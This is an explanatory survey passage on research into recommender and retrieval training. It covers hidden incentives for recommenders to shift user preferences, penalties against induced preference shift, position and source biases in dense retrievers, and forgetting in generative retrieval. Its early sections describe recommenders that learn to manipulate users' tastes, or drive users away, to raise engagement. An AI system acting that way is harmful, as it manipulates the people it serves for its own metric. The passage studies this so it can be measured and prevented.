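Engineers might try to avoid the problem by keeping a recommender short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that the training method can make this fail even if the objective stays the same. They call an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the system would not learn it. They studied incentives for a system to change its own future data, for example by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

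In one test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its reward by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point at the next step. The agent's learning rule counted only the immediate reward, so it should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Agents that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores, so the outer loop copied them, and large populations often learned to cooperate.

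Even without an outer loop, Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, led to cooperation 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The agent tended to repeat its last action, so its estimates for the current action included points that the previous one had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, which they scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. Showing an article raised the user's interest in its topic, and how often each type of user visited depended on their interest in the top article. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed who used the service faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained. When the two methods were compared at equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift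 only above 60 per cent accuracy, and less drift below that. Some drift was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the environment, so the evidence for a revealed incentive is the difference between the training methods.

One proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner between copies of the environment so that it doesn't benefit from changes it has caused. It worked well in the simple tests but not in the news recommender. Real platforms also have outer loops. Instagram, for example, searches automatically for action weights, and the metrics this search targets could include gains from changing what users want. The toy experiments are a reason to check whether this happens, but they aren't evidence that it does.

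### Estimating a preference shift before deployment

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a method for predicting how a recommender will affect users' tastes before anyone uses it. They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check.

In the simulation, users' tastes and items are directions on a circle, and engagement rises as an item's direction gets closer to the user's. Users choose from the items they are shown, favouring those that suit them. They expect future recommendations to resemble the current ones, and their tastes drift towards what those recommendations would satisfy, although current tastes carry nine times the weight of possible new ones. Users' tastes start near 130 degrees, but their choices are most consistent when their tastes are near 270 degrees,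 with a lower peak near 80. Consistent users produce more engagement, so a recommender that optimises for long-term engagement can increase it by moving users' tastes to 270 degrees.

The method uses records that a platform would have of which items it showed and which ones users chose. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each to estimate a user's next preferences from their history. A separate choice model, which the designers must supply, converts these preferences into predicted choices, and training compares the predictions with what the user chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the method has that recommender select items, draws a choice from the network's predictions, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected preferences at each future step.

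These estimates were almost as accurate as exact calculations that used the true rules of preference change. They stayed fairly accurate when the choice model was somewhat wrong. The network also predicted how tastes would drift under a random recommender that had not generated the training data. This was a fairly easy test because half the data came from a recommender that showed the same random mix 80 per cent of the time.

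To judge a preference shift, Carroll and colleagues needed to know how preferences would have moved without the recommender. The ideal comparison would be a person who could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect such data. They used a random recommender as an approximation and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. In the simulation, these shifts mostly moved users towards 80 degrees, while the long-term recommender drove them to 270.

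They then scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have had under random recommendations. The penalised objective adds the three scores with equal weight. A recommender scores badly if users come to enjoy things they would not have wanted initially, or without its influence.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by natural tastes | Sum |
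|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users chose items they would not have wanted earlier. The short-sighted recommender caused a milder version of the same shift. The penalty kept tastes much closer to both baselines and cut the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised recommenders were optimising the sum, so its rise mainly confirms that training worked. Whether users are better off depends on whether the baselines are good.

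Those recommenders trained on the true simulated users, but a real platform could not safely train on its own users this way. When the recommenders trained on the network's imitation of users instead, the penalised long-term recommender still scored 15.52 with the true simulated users, against 3.36 without the penalty. The network's estimates ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, so a platform that relied on them would have underestimated the harm from the worse recommender.

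### What the simulated user is assumed to do

Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a reinforcement learning recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences. Their results prove that such an incentive can exist and that standard training can lead a recommender to act on it. The results cannot show how far real people's tastes move, because the researchers wrote the rules by which tastes change. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained simulated recommenders to shift political beliefs, and likewise says that the work does not aim to prove that this is happening now. Measuring the effect on real users takes field experiments.

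Different assumptions can reverse the result, and boredom is the simplest example. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of highly personalised recommendations and note that this creates a negative feedback loop, which their own model leaves out. An appendix by Jiang and colleagues shows how much the direction of feedback matters. If each viewing multiplies a user's interest in an item by 1 + k, interest that starts at 1 rises to 6.7 after 20 viewings when k is 0.1 and falls to 0.12 when k is −0.1. In the second case, interest settles down no matter how the recommender chooses items.

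People may also notice the influence and resist it. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user's opinion x on a scale from −1 to 1. After clicking on a recommendation u, the user's opinion becomes

new x = α × x₀ + β × x + (1 − α − β) × u

where x₀ is the original opinion and α and β set how strongly the original and current opinions count. If the user doesn't click, u drops out, and the opinion moves back towards x₀.

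In one example, a user starts at −1, strongly against some proposal, and the platform always recommends articles at +1. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, a user who clicks every time ends up at 0.25, mildly in favour. A user who gradually stops clicking returns to −1. A user who clicks less only when their opinion has drifted beyond a chosen limit, here 0.3, ends up between −1 and −0.7 and can keep using the platform. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh find cases where resisting leaves users better off overall, even though they consume less.

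The proofs assume that the platform keeps making the same recommendation. A platform that learned from the missing clicks might switch to something the user would not resist. The third strategy also requires users to remember their original opinion accurately and still want to stay near it.

These models also differ in whether a preference shift outlasts the recommender. In the main simulation by Jiang and colleagues, interest in an item changes only when the user sees it, so the user would keep the new tastes indefinitely if the platform switched the recommender off. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's example, the user's opinion moves 60 per cent of the way back to its original value at every step without a click. Both results follow directly from the assumed rules, so neither is evidence about how long such shifts last in people.

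### Judging a change when the standard moves

Even someone who knew a user's preferences perfectly might not be able to tell whether a change in them was bad. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. His original preferences imply that the recommender should never show them and his new ones imply that it always should, so no behaviour is best by both standards.

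The same numbers could represent influence that most people would welcome, so the fact that the recommender produced the new preferences is not enough reason to disregard them. The mathematics does not distinguish manipulation from education, so someone has to make that judgement from outside the model.

Always deferring to the original preferences causes other problems. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition would push him into a life he would then dislike, and would keep him there. If the assistant had first met Bob when he was already a conspiracy theorist, it would work to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, six of which are in the table, and find problems with all eight.

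| Whose preferences count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | It can pay to make the user easier to satisfy |
| The user's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The user's at the start | Old preferences become locked in, or the later person suffers for them |
| Those the user would have had without the system | The system cannot help users improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
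| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to decide which |
| Every set the user could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only option that all of them accept |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement come closest to the first row. The penalised recommender of 2022 combines the standards in the first, third and fourth rows, which limits the damage if one of them is poor but doesn't establish that their sum is a good standard. Dean and Morgenstern's alternative to maximising ratings belongs in the third row. Their algorithm chooses a mix of items that keeps preferences roughly where they started, provided the catalogue is varied enough. This would prevent the drift towards a single item, but also changes such as acquiring a taste for jazz.

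The last row is a proposal by Carroll and colleagues to allow influence only if the user would rate the outcome at least as highly as inaction under all the preferences they could come to have. This permits some influence, such as lessons the user would welcome both before and after. In Bob's case, the rule allows only inaction.

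## Experiments on search models: what relevance training teaches them to prefer

In the simulations, researchers wrote the rules for how recommendations changed people. With search models, researchers can experiment more directly on a real system. They can train copies of one retriever on datasets that differ in a single respect, freeze the copies and have them rank the same documents. No users or logs are involved, so any difference between the copies lies in their weights and, apart from random variation, comes from the training data.

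Most retrievers in these experiments started as pretrained language models and learned relevance with the InfoNCE loss. Many trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of web-search queries with passages that annotators marked as relevant. The usual measure is NDCG, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the list. NDCG@10 counts only the top ten. If a query has one relevant document, its NDCG@10 is 1 when that document comes first, 0.63 when it comes second, 0.29 when it comes tenth and 0 when it is missing from the top ten.

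### Where the answer sits in a document

Many retrievers find a document more easily when the text that answers the query is near its beginning. Some researchers attribute this bias to architecture, because in models that process text from left to right, each word can draw on earlier words but not later ones, which gives early words more influence. But models that process text in both directions show the same bias. The training data could also be responsible, because news articles put their main facts first and the relevant text in MS MARCO tends to come early in its documents. Yu and colleagues tested the training data explanation by changing the data while keeping each architecture fixed.

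The researchers divided English Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write queries that only one part could answer. They then checked the queries with three rerankers, which are less sensitive to position than retrievers because they read the query and the text together. They kept a query only if all three rerankers scored the intended part at least 0.3 points above each of the others, which left about 16 per cent of the 2.9 million candidates. In a separate check, a language model judged that 90 per cent of the remaining queries were answered only in the intended part.

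The researchers drew four training sets of about 41,000 examples each from this pool, with the same mix of document lengths. The answers were all at the beginning of the documents in one set, all in the middle in another, all at the end in a third, and spread evenly in the fourth. The researchers trained eight pretrained models on each set, producing 32 retrievers. The models included BERT, which reads in both directions, Qwen3-0.6B, which reads from left to right, and a version of TinyLlama with no explicit encoding of word position.

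After training, all eight models favoured passages with the answer in the position most common in their training data. The table gives NDCG@10 for Qwen3-0.6B on a test that groups questions by how many characters into the passage the answer starts. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Answers in the training data | Answer at 0–100 | Answer at 200–300 | Answer beyond 500 | Position sensitivity |
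|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the beginning | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| All in the middle | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| All at the end | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Spread evenly | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

The last column is the position sensitivity index, which compares the best and worst of the test's six position groups:

index = 1 − (lowest score ÷ highest score)

For the retriever trained on early answers, the index is 1 − 0.40/0.69 = 0.42, so its worst group scored 42 per cent below its best. An index of 0 means the position of the answer makes no difference to the score. A retriever that did equally badly at every position would also get 0, so the index means little without the average score.

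Balanced training cut the index by 56 to 87 per cent across three test collections, compared with the most sensitive of each model's three skewed versions. Compared with the least sensitive version, the cut on the test in the table was 39 to 76 per cent, depending on the model. Balanced training hardly reduced average performance, and on the same test it gave the best average for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

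The opening of a Wikipedia article differs from its end in content as well as position, so the retrievers might have learned to favour introductory content rather than early position. To check, the researchers tested two of the models by moving the same piece of text to the beginning, middle or end of its document and leaving the rest unchanged. The move changed average NDCG@10 by between 0.17 and 0.38 in the skewed versions and by less than 0.01 in the balanced versions. In the Qwen3 retriever trained on early answers, content still accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in average scores, and position for 67 per cent.

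Training seems to have taught the retrievers which part of a document to encode. In the Qwen3 retriever trained on early answers, deleting the first third of a document changed its embedding by 0.257 on average, and deleting the last third changed it by only 0.029. With training on late answers, the changes were 0.035 for the first third and 0.278 for the last. Unlike in the two-feature example, the relevant documents did not carry a mark that the irrelevant ones lacked. The result resembles the feature suppression that Robinson and colleagues found in image encoders.

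Yu and colleagues had also predicted that the training data would override tendencies left by pretraining, and in the rankings it did. Qwen3's embeddings originally depended much more on the last third of a document than on the first, and training on early answers reversed this. The embeddings of some other models changed less completely. In one test, the researchers moved the relevant text through ten positions in a document and measured how similar the document's embedding was to the query's. The position with the highest similarity clearly followed the training data in five of the eight models. For GPT-2-medium, similarity was highest when the text was at the very end, whether the training answers had come early, in the middle or late. Its embeddings kept the pretrained tendency even though its rankings followed the new data.

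A developer who chooses a retriever by its score on a standard benchmark may pick one that is biased toward the start of documents. In FEVER, a benchmark of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, most of the evidence comes near the start of a document. Retrievers trained on early answers averaged 0.491 on it, against 0.357 for the balanced ones. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims with evidence spread more widely, the balanced retrievers did better, scoring 0.393 against 0.351.

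The researchers used synthetic training queries and left out hard negatives, which are irrelevant documents chosen because they resemble relevant ones. Production systems often train on hard negatives, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a deployed search engine.

### Documents that look relevant to any query

A relevance prior, unlike position bias, does not depend on the query. Valentini and colleagues created such a prior by tagging relevant and unjudged documents with the string "[X]" at different rates. They trained two small models on 1,000 queries, each with one relevant answer from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and added about 200,000 unjudged answers of similar topic and length. In the test set, half the relevant documents had the tag, so it no longer predicted relevance.

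The experiments measured each document's findability, which is the average of 1/rank over the queries it is relevant to, counting 0 for any rank below 100th place. A document relevant to two queries that ranks first for one and fourth for the other has a findability of (1 + 0.25)/2, or about 0.63. Untagged documents had lower findability when the tags in training were imbalanced, and the gap grew with the imbalance. Retrievers trained on balanced tags showed no gap.

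BM25 showed none either. BM25 is a long-established formula that scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight and correcting for document length. It isn't trained on relevance labels, which makes it a useful control. If BM25 also has trouble finding certain documents, the difficulty probably comes from the documents or the queries.

Valentini and colleagues then looked for priors in three widely used retrievers: BGE, NV-Embed and GTE. They took about 2.3 million documents labelled relevant in BGE's training data and 13 million used as negatives, and computed BGE's embedding of each. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups using only the document embeddings, without any queries. A perfect relevance judge would have little basis for the distinction, because almost any document is relevant to some query.

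The classifier worked on new documents from several benchmarks. Given one relevant and one unjudged document from FEVER, it scored the relevant one higher about 93 per cent of the time. The figure was about 84 per cent for MIRACL (a set of Wikipedia paragraphs), 76 per cent for questions people had typed into Google, and 62 per cent for MS MARCO. On SciFact and a medical benchmark, the classifier did no better than chance.

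A classifier could succeed by using information already in the pretrained model. When the researchers repeated the exercise with Mistral-7B, the language model BGE was built from, the classifier did worse on eight of ten benchmarks, and clearly worse on five. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened the signal, although some of it came from pretraining. BGE's fine-tuning data also included tasks such as clustering, so relevance labels may not explain the whole increase.

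Classifiers built on the three retrievers' embeddings gave similar scores to the same documents, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.69. But the retrievers' training data overlapped heavily, and all three classifiers learned from the same labels. This weakens the evidence for a shared prior, because it would make the scores more similar even if the retrievers had learned different preferences.

These preferences plausibly come from how people build benchmarks. FEVER's claims are based on heavily visited Wikipedia articles, so its relevant documents tend to cover well-known subjects. MIRACL's questions are based on the first 100 words of articles, which favours introductory paragraphs. Valentini and colleagues gave a language model 500 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring documents and asked it how the groups differed, to describe what the classifier had picked up. A second model then used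 the description to sort new documents. For Stack Exchange answers, the description was that high-scoring answers explain theory and low-scoring ones give practical steps, and the second model was right 74 per cent of the time. Someone looking for a short repair guide could therefore get worse results.

In most of the benchmarks, relevant documents with higher classifier scores were easier for all three retrievers to find, while BM25 showed no consistent pattern. Other differences between the documents could explain this, since a document full of names, for example, may attract more specific queries. The researchers therefore matched 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs from the top tenth of scores with paragraphs from the bottom tenth that were similar in length, vocabulary, density of names and numbers, and position in the article. In one pair, the paragraphs were about Britain's National Railway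 Museum and a commercial building in a small Iowa town. A language model wrote four queries for each paragraph.

The high-scoring paragraphs were still substantially easier for all three retrievers to retrieve. The gap was much smaller for BM25, but even that gap suggests that the matching did not remove every difference in difficulty. Valentini and colleagues treat only the tagging experiment as causal evidence. They also found no sign that priors lower retrieval quality overall, and some low-scoring documents, such as badly formatted commercial pages, may deserve their low scores.

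### Machine-written text

Source bias is a tendency to rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Earlier researchers had mostly found it in retrievers already trained on relevance labels, so they could not tell whether that training was the cause. Huang and colleagues compared 13 retrievers, trained in different ways, on 14 datasets that mix human-written passages with versions rewritten by the language model Llama 2.

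Their measure looks only at who wrote the top five results. A result at rank i has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i), which gives 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39 for the five ranks. Then

ΔNDSR@5 = (weight of human-written results − weight of machine-written results) ÷ total weight

The measure is +1 if people wrote all five results and −1 if a machine did. If the human-written results are at ranks 1, 3 and 5, their weights add up to 1.89. The weights of the machine-written results, at ranks 2 and 4, add up to 1.06, and the measure is +0.28. It does not depend on whether any of the results answer the query.

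Contriever, a retriever that first learns without relevance labels by matching pieces of the same document, averaged +0.280 on MS MARCO, the same score as in that example. After relevance fine-tuning on MS MARCO, it averaged +0.012, close to an even mix. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three such retrievers and tested each on all 14 datasets. In 34 of the 42 comparisons, the results shifted towards machine-written text. In the other eight, the retriever had favoured machine-written text before fine-tuning, which weakened that preference. For instance, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require more than one document, Contriever moved from −0.273 to −0.004.

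After fine-tuning, 38 of the 42 averages were below zero, most by less than 0.1. Relevance training thus moved quite different starting points towards a mild preference for machine-written text. Five other retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels also favoured machine-written text on every dataset, and the preference was statistically significant in 61 of 70 cases. General-purpose embedding models, which had more varied training, differed in which kind of text they favoured. BCE favoured human-written text on 12 of the 14 datasets, while GTE favoured machine-written text on 13.

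In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) made a similar comparison on SciFact and NQ320K (a large set of Google questions with Wikipedia answers). They also trained retrievers on each dataset's own passages, using either the original human text or Llama 2's rewrite. The table shows how often Contriever ranked the human-written or machine-written version of the relevant passage first.

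| Contriever's relevance training | SciFact, human | SciFact, machine | NQ320K, human | NQ320K, machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| The dataset's human-written passages | 26.0% | 30.7% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| The dataset's machine-written passages | 20.0% | 36.0% | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Across four retrievers and two datasets, seven of the eight combinations favoured machine-written text after MS MARCO training. Only five of the eight had shifted towards it, although Xion and Nejdl describe the shift as consistent. The other three had started with a strong preference for machine-written text, which weakened in two cases and slightly reversed in one. This fits the pattern in Huang and colleagues' results. Two of the retrievers had become so poor at SciFact that they ranked either version of the relevant passage first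 for fewer than 30 of the 300 queries, so their apparent preferences are based on very few cases.

The last two rows of the table give a cleaner comparison, because the queries and the meaning of the passages stay the same and only the wording changes. For all four retrievers on both datasets, training on machine-written passages produced a stronger preference for machine-written text, or a weaker preference for human-written text, than training on the human originals did.

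The theory of shortcuts does not fully explain this result. If every passage in a training set is machine-written, machine authorship cannot help to separate positives from negatives, so the two-feature model would predict no change in the weight given to it. Xion and Nejdl suggest that the retrievers overfit to the style of the text they trained on. They may have become better at matching queries to familiar wording. But familiarity does not explain why human-written passages in MS MARCO would lead retrievers to favour machine-written text. At least two processes may be involved, and neither explains why training on SciFact's human-written passages left some retrievers, but not others, favouring machine-written text.

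Relevant passages in MS MARCO and machine-written passages both tend to have low perplexity, so fluency could be the shortcut. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, Huang and colleagues found that lower perplexity went with higher retrieval scores, but only very weakly. The correlations were between −0.033 and −0.021, which accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Most of these pairs differ greatly in subject, which could hide a small effect that matters between two versions of the same passage.

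Xion and Nejdl attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever, used it to measure the perplexity of paired versions, and checked whether the version with lower perplexity got the higher retrieval score. Agreement was close to the 50 per cent expected by chance and often below it. For Contriever on SciFact, it was 42 per cent before MS MARCO training and 46 per cent after. The perplexity figures may be unreliable, because the layer was trained to work with the original BERT and the retrievers' weights had since changed. Still, both studies give reason to doubt that fluency alone explains much of the bias.

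The choice of negatives has a clearer effect. Huang and colleagues trained BERT on MS MARCO with three sets of negatives. When the negatives were passages relevant to other queries, ΔNDSR@5 averaged −0.023. Adding one hard negative per query from the wider collection brought it to −0.097, and using only the hard negative brought it to −0.109. This order matches the theory, which predicts a stronger bias when positives and negatives differ more in style. But hard negatives also make the task more difficult, and the least biased model was worse at retrieval, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of style.

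The bias can also be reduced without retraining. Huang and colleagues found that rewriting a human passage with Llama 2 tended to move its embedding in the same direction across datasets. That direction partly coincided with the average difference between relevant and irrelevant passages. They removed it from each embedding v with

v′ = v − (v · n)n

where n is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction, estimated from datasets other than the one under test. In five retrievers, averaged over five datasets, between 10 and 67 per cent of the original preference remained. This locates much of the preference in a single direction of the embedding space, whatever features of the text put it there.

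### Several biases in one document

A small preference may only decide between documents with similar scores, but several together can outweigh whether a document contains the answer. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents from a dataset that records which sentence in a Wikipedia article states a given fact. This let them change one property at a time while controlling where the answer appeared. Each test used 250 queries.

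When two documents both contained the answer, retrievers gave a higher score to the one that was shorter, placed the answer earlier, repeated the name from the query, or spelled the name the same way as the query. For example, if the query said "US", they scored a document containing "US" above one containing "United States". Adding unrelated sentences to a document that still contained the answer lowered its score. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the extra text dilutes the answer because the retriever has to compress the whole document into one embedding.

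They then tested whether these preferences outweighed the presence of the answer, using pairs of documents. One document repeated the name from the query twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without answering the question. The other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. For a query about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the first document repeated the title and said that the game had received mixed reviews. The second named Ubisoft as the publisher in the middle of sentences about a town in Nigeria.

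| Retriever | Queries for which the document with the answer scored higher |
|---|---|
| Contriever, without relevance labels | 0.4% |
| RetroMAE, trained on MS MARCO | 0.4% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 0.8% |
| Dragon-RoBERTa | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR, trained on MS MARCO | 2.4% |
| ColBERT v2 | 7.6% |
| ReasonIR-8B | 8.0% |

Even the best retriever chose the document with the answer only 20 times out of 250. These failures are partly understandable, because most of that document is about something else, and a single embedding that summarised it faithfully would be far from the query. But ColBERT, which keeps a separate embedding for each word or word-piece instead of compressing the document into one, did only slightly better than most of the other retrievers.

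Fayyaz and colleagues tested finished retrievers and did not vary their training, so this experiment cannot show that relevance training caused the failure. Contriever failed almost every time, with or without fine-tuning on MS MARCO. In a simpler test that changed only whether the opening sentence contained the answer, unsupervised Contriever tended to score the document without the answer higher, while the two Dragon retrievers recognised the answer best. The researchers attribute this difference to supervision. Relevance labels can therefore improve a retriever's recognition of answers while leaving it vulnerable to superficial matches. The researchers also cite earlier work by João Coelho and others, who found that the preference for early text first appears in contrastive pretraining and grows with fine-tuning on MS MARCO.

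### How far the preferences carry

The position bias carried over to languages that were not in the relevance training. Yu and colleagues tested the four Qwen3 retrievers, which had learned relevance only from English data, in Arabic, Chinese, French, Japanese, Korean and Russian. Each skewed retriever kept its preference in every language. On 66,639 questions written by Korean speakers, the retriever trained on early answers scored 0.64 when the answer was in the first 100 characters and 0.30 when it was beyond 500. The retriever trained on late answers scored 0.35 and 0.60, respectively. The original Qwen3 model scored below 0.05 everywhere, so the pattern emerged only with fine-tuning. Because the bias also appears in human-written Korean, quirks of English phrasing or of GPT-4o-mini's queries can hardly explain it.

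The bias also affected the answers of a separate language model that used the retrieved passages. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the top passage from each retriever and scored its answers by word overlap with the correct ones. With the retriever trained on early answers, it scored 52 out of 100 on questions whose answers came in the first 100 characters and 29 on those whose answers came after the first 500. With the balanced retriever, it scored 48 and 45. Qwen3-8B's weights didn't change, so the bias affected its answers only through the choice of passages. Fayyaz and colleagues found a more harmful effect. When they added a false answer to the document full of superficial matches, every retriever they tested preferred that document to the one with the true answer. GPT-4o models given the false document answered less accurately than they did with no document.

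A learned preference can continue after it stops being useful. In the "[X]" tag experiment, the retrievers kept favouring tagged documents in a test set where the tag no longer predicted relevance. This meets the removal test in that training had stopped and the shortcut no longer helped, but only in a limited form, because the retrievers were still ranking documents by relevance.

The evidence so far suggests that further training easily overwrites these preferences. Contriever's early preference for human-written text on MS MARCO almost disappeared with relevance training, and Qwen3's emphasis on the ends of documents reversed when it was trained on data with the answers at the beginning. In both cases, the new data worked against the old tendency. None of these experiments further trained a retriever that had learned a bias from relevance training on balanced or unrelated data, so they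 give no estimate of how long such a bias would last.

Experiments provide strong evidence that training data can cause a retriever's preferences based on position and the artificial tag, because those preferences changed when researchers changed the data. Balancing the data greatly reduced the position bias and prevented the tag from producing a bias. For machine-written text, experiments have partly established the cause but not which features are responsible. All these results concern models that rank documents or systems that read the documents those models select. Experiments on a retriever that outputs only embeddings cannot show whether relevance training would also change how a language model writes, reasons or describes its priorities.

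## What retrieval and recommendation training does to a general language model

In generative retrieval, a language model uses the same weights to select items and to write text, so researchers can check directly whether learning to select items changes how the model writes.

### How generative retrieval works

Each document or product gets a short code, and a language model learns to output the code of the document that answers a query or the product a customer will buy next. To make these codes, often called semantic IDs, a separate model turns each item's description into an embedding, and a procedure called residual quantisation replaces the embedding with a few entries from fixed lists of vectors. The procedure picks the closest vector in the first list, subtracts it from the embedding, picks the vector in the second list closest to the remainder, and so on.

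Suppose an embedding is (0.9, 0.3). If the first list contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the procedure picks (1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.3). If the second list contains (0, 0.25) and (0, −0.25), it matches the remainder to (0, 0.25). Both choices are first in their lists, so the item's code is 1-1. Items with similar descriptions tend to share the first parts of their codes.

Engineers add the parts of the codes to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, the units of text it predicts. They then fine-tune the model to give the correct code a high probability. When someone searches, the model generates several codes and ranks them by probability. The labels used in training, which may be relevance judgements, clicks or purchases, determine the ranking objective.

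YouTube uses this method to find candidate videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how YouTube's engineers fine-tune a pretrained language model on videos that users clicked on. A hand-designed reward determines how likely each click is to enter the training sample.

### Losing the ability to predict ordinary text

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a neural network trains on something new. Fu, Katevas and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?*, measured it with perplexity:

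perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 to two successive tokens, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each had been one of four equally likely tokens.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million weights, to retrieve documents from a subset of MS MARCO. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 31.69 to 6,956 within 25 updates and reached about 54,000 by the end. A larger Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion weights, ended at about 648,000. A model that gave every token in Qwen3's vocabulary the same probability would have scored better, at roughly 150,000, because the larger model gave extremely low probabilities to many of the tokens that actually came next. The damage was smaller, but still severe, when the researchers trained the models on a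 collection of Google questions, with final perplexities ranging from about 2,500 to 10,300.

Training had three stages. The model first learned to output each document's code from its text, then trained on machine-generated queries, and finally on queries written by people. Perplexity rose about 200-fold within the first 25 updates, all of which were in the document stage, before the model had seen any queries or relevance labels. Learning to output codes therefore caused this early damage, though relevance training may have added more later.

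The loss compares each part of a code only with the alternatives allowed in that position. It does not include the probabilities of ordinary words, which changed only because the same weights produce both codes and words. This side effect erased most of what the model had learned about text.

Fu and colleagues found that the model's loss on ordinary text increased almost entirely because the relative probabilities of ordinary words had changed. Item codes took up only 4 per cent of the probability on that text and accounted for 0.58 per cent of the increase. The internal representations in the model's last layer also changed, pointing in largely the opposite direction to the original model's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.6.

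### A penalty that preserves language

Fu and colleagues could prevent most of this damage. During training, they gave the model short text prompts and had it write continuations of up to 32 tokens. A frozen copy of the original model read the same text and gave its own probabilities for each next token. The researchers then added a penalty to the retrieval loss:

penalty = sum of p₀ × ln(p₀ ÷ p)

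The sum is over all possible next tokens. Here p₀ is the original model's probability for a token, and p is the current model's. If the original model gave two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the current model gives each 0.5, the penalty is 0.37. The penalty is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

With the penalty, Qwen3-0.6B finished with a perplexity of 88 instead of 54,000. Its Recall@10, the share of queries for which the relevant document appeared in the top ten, fell only from 0.639 to 0.635. The model could therefore learn retrieval without losing its ability to write. On the Google questions, the penalty lowered Recall@10 more, from 0.740 to 0.658, although adjusting the penalty's strength during training recovered most of the drop.

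A perplexity of 88 is still nearly three times the original model's, and the two models' most likely next token matched in only 46 per cent of positions. Fu and colleagues ran most comparisons once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. They did not test whether the model could still answer questions or solve problems.

### Falling to chance on general benchmarks

Verma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did test those abilities in *ORBIT*. They fine-tuned Gemma3-1B, a model with about a billion weights already trained to follow instructions, on Amazon reviews. The model received the codes of up to 20 products a customer had reviewed and learned to predict the code of the next one. The researchers tested it before and after fine-tuning on eight benchmarks covering subjects such as arithmetic, science and reading.

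Within about 2,000 steps, or 32,000 training examples, the model lost essentially all the ability these benchmarks measure. Its score fell to zero on three tests that required written answers. On two multiple-choice tests, it did no better than a system that always picks the most common answer.

Averaging the original and final weights after training did not recover both abilities, whatever the proportions. Verma and colleagues therefore averaged the weights during training. They tracked the share of weights whose sign had changed since the start. Whenever it exceeded a limit, such as 0.7 per cent, they reset each of the language model's original weights to the midpoint between its current and starting values. A weight that had moved from 0.2 to −0.1 would be reset to 0.05. Training then continued, and in the later part of the run the averaging happened about every 3,000 steps.

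The table shows the results with a limit of 0.7 per cent. The benchmark scores are averages out of 100, and Recall@10 is a percentage.

| Model and products | Benchmarks, original | Benchmarks, ordinary training | Benchmarks, with averaging | Recall@10, ordinary training | Recall@10, with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, sports | 35.7 | 15.5 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
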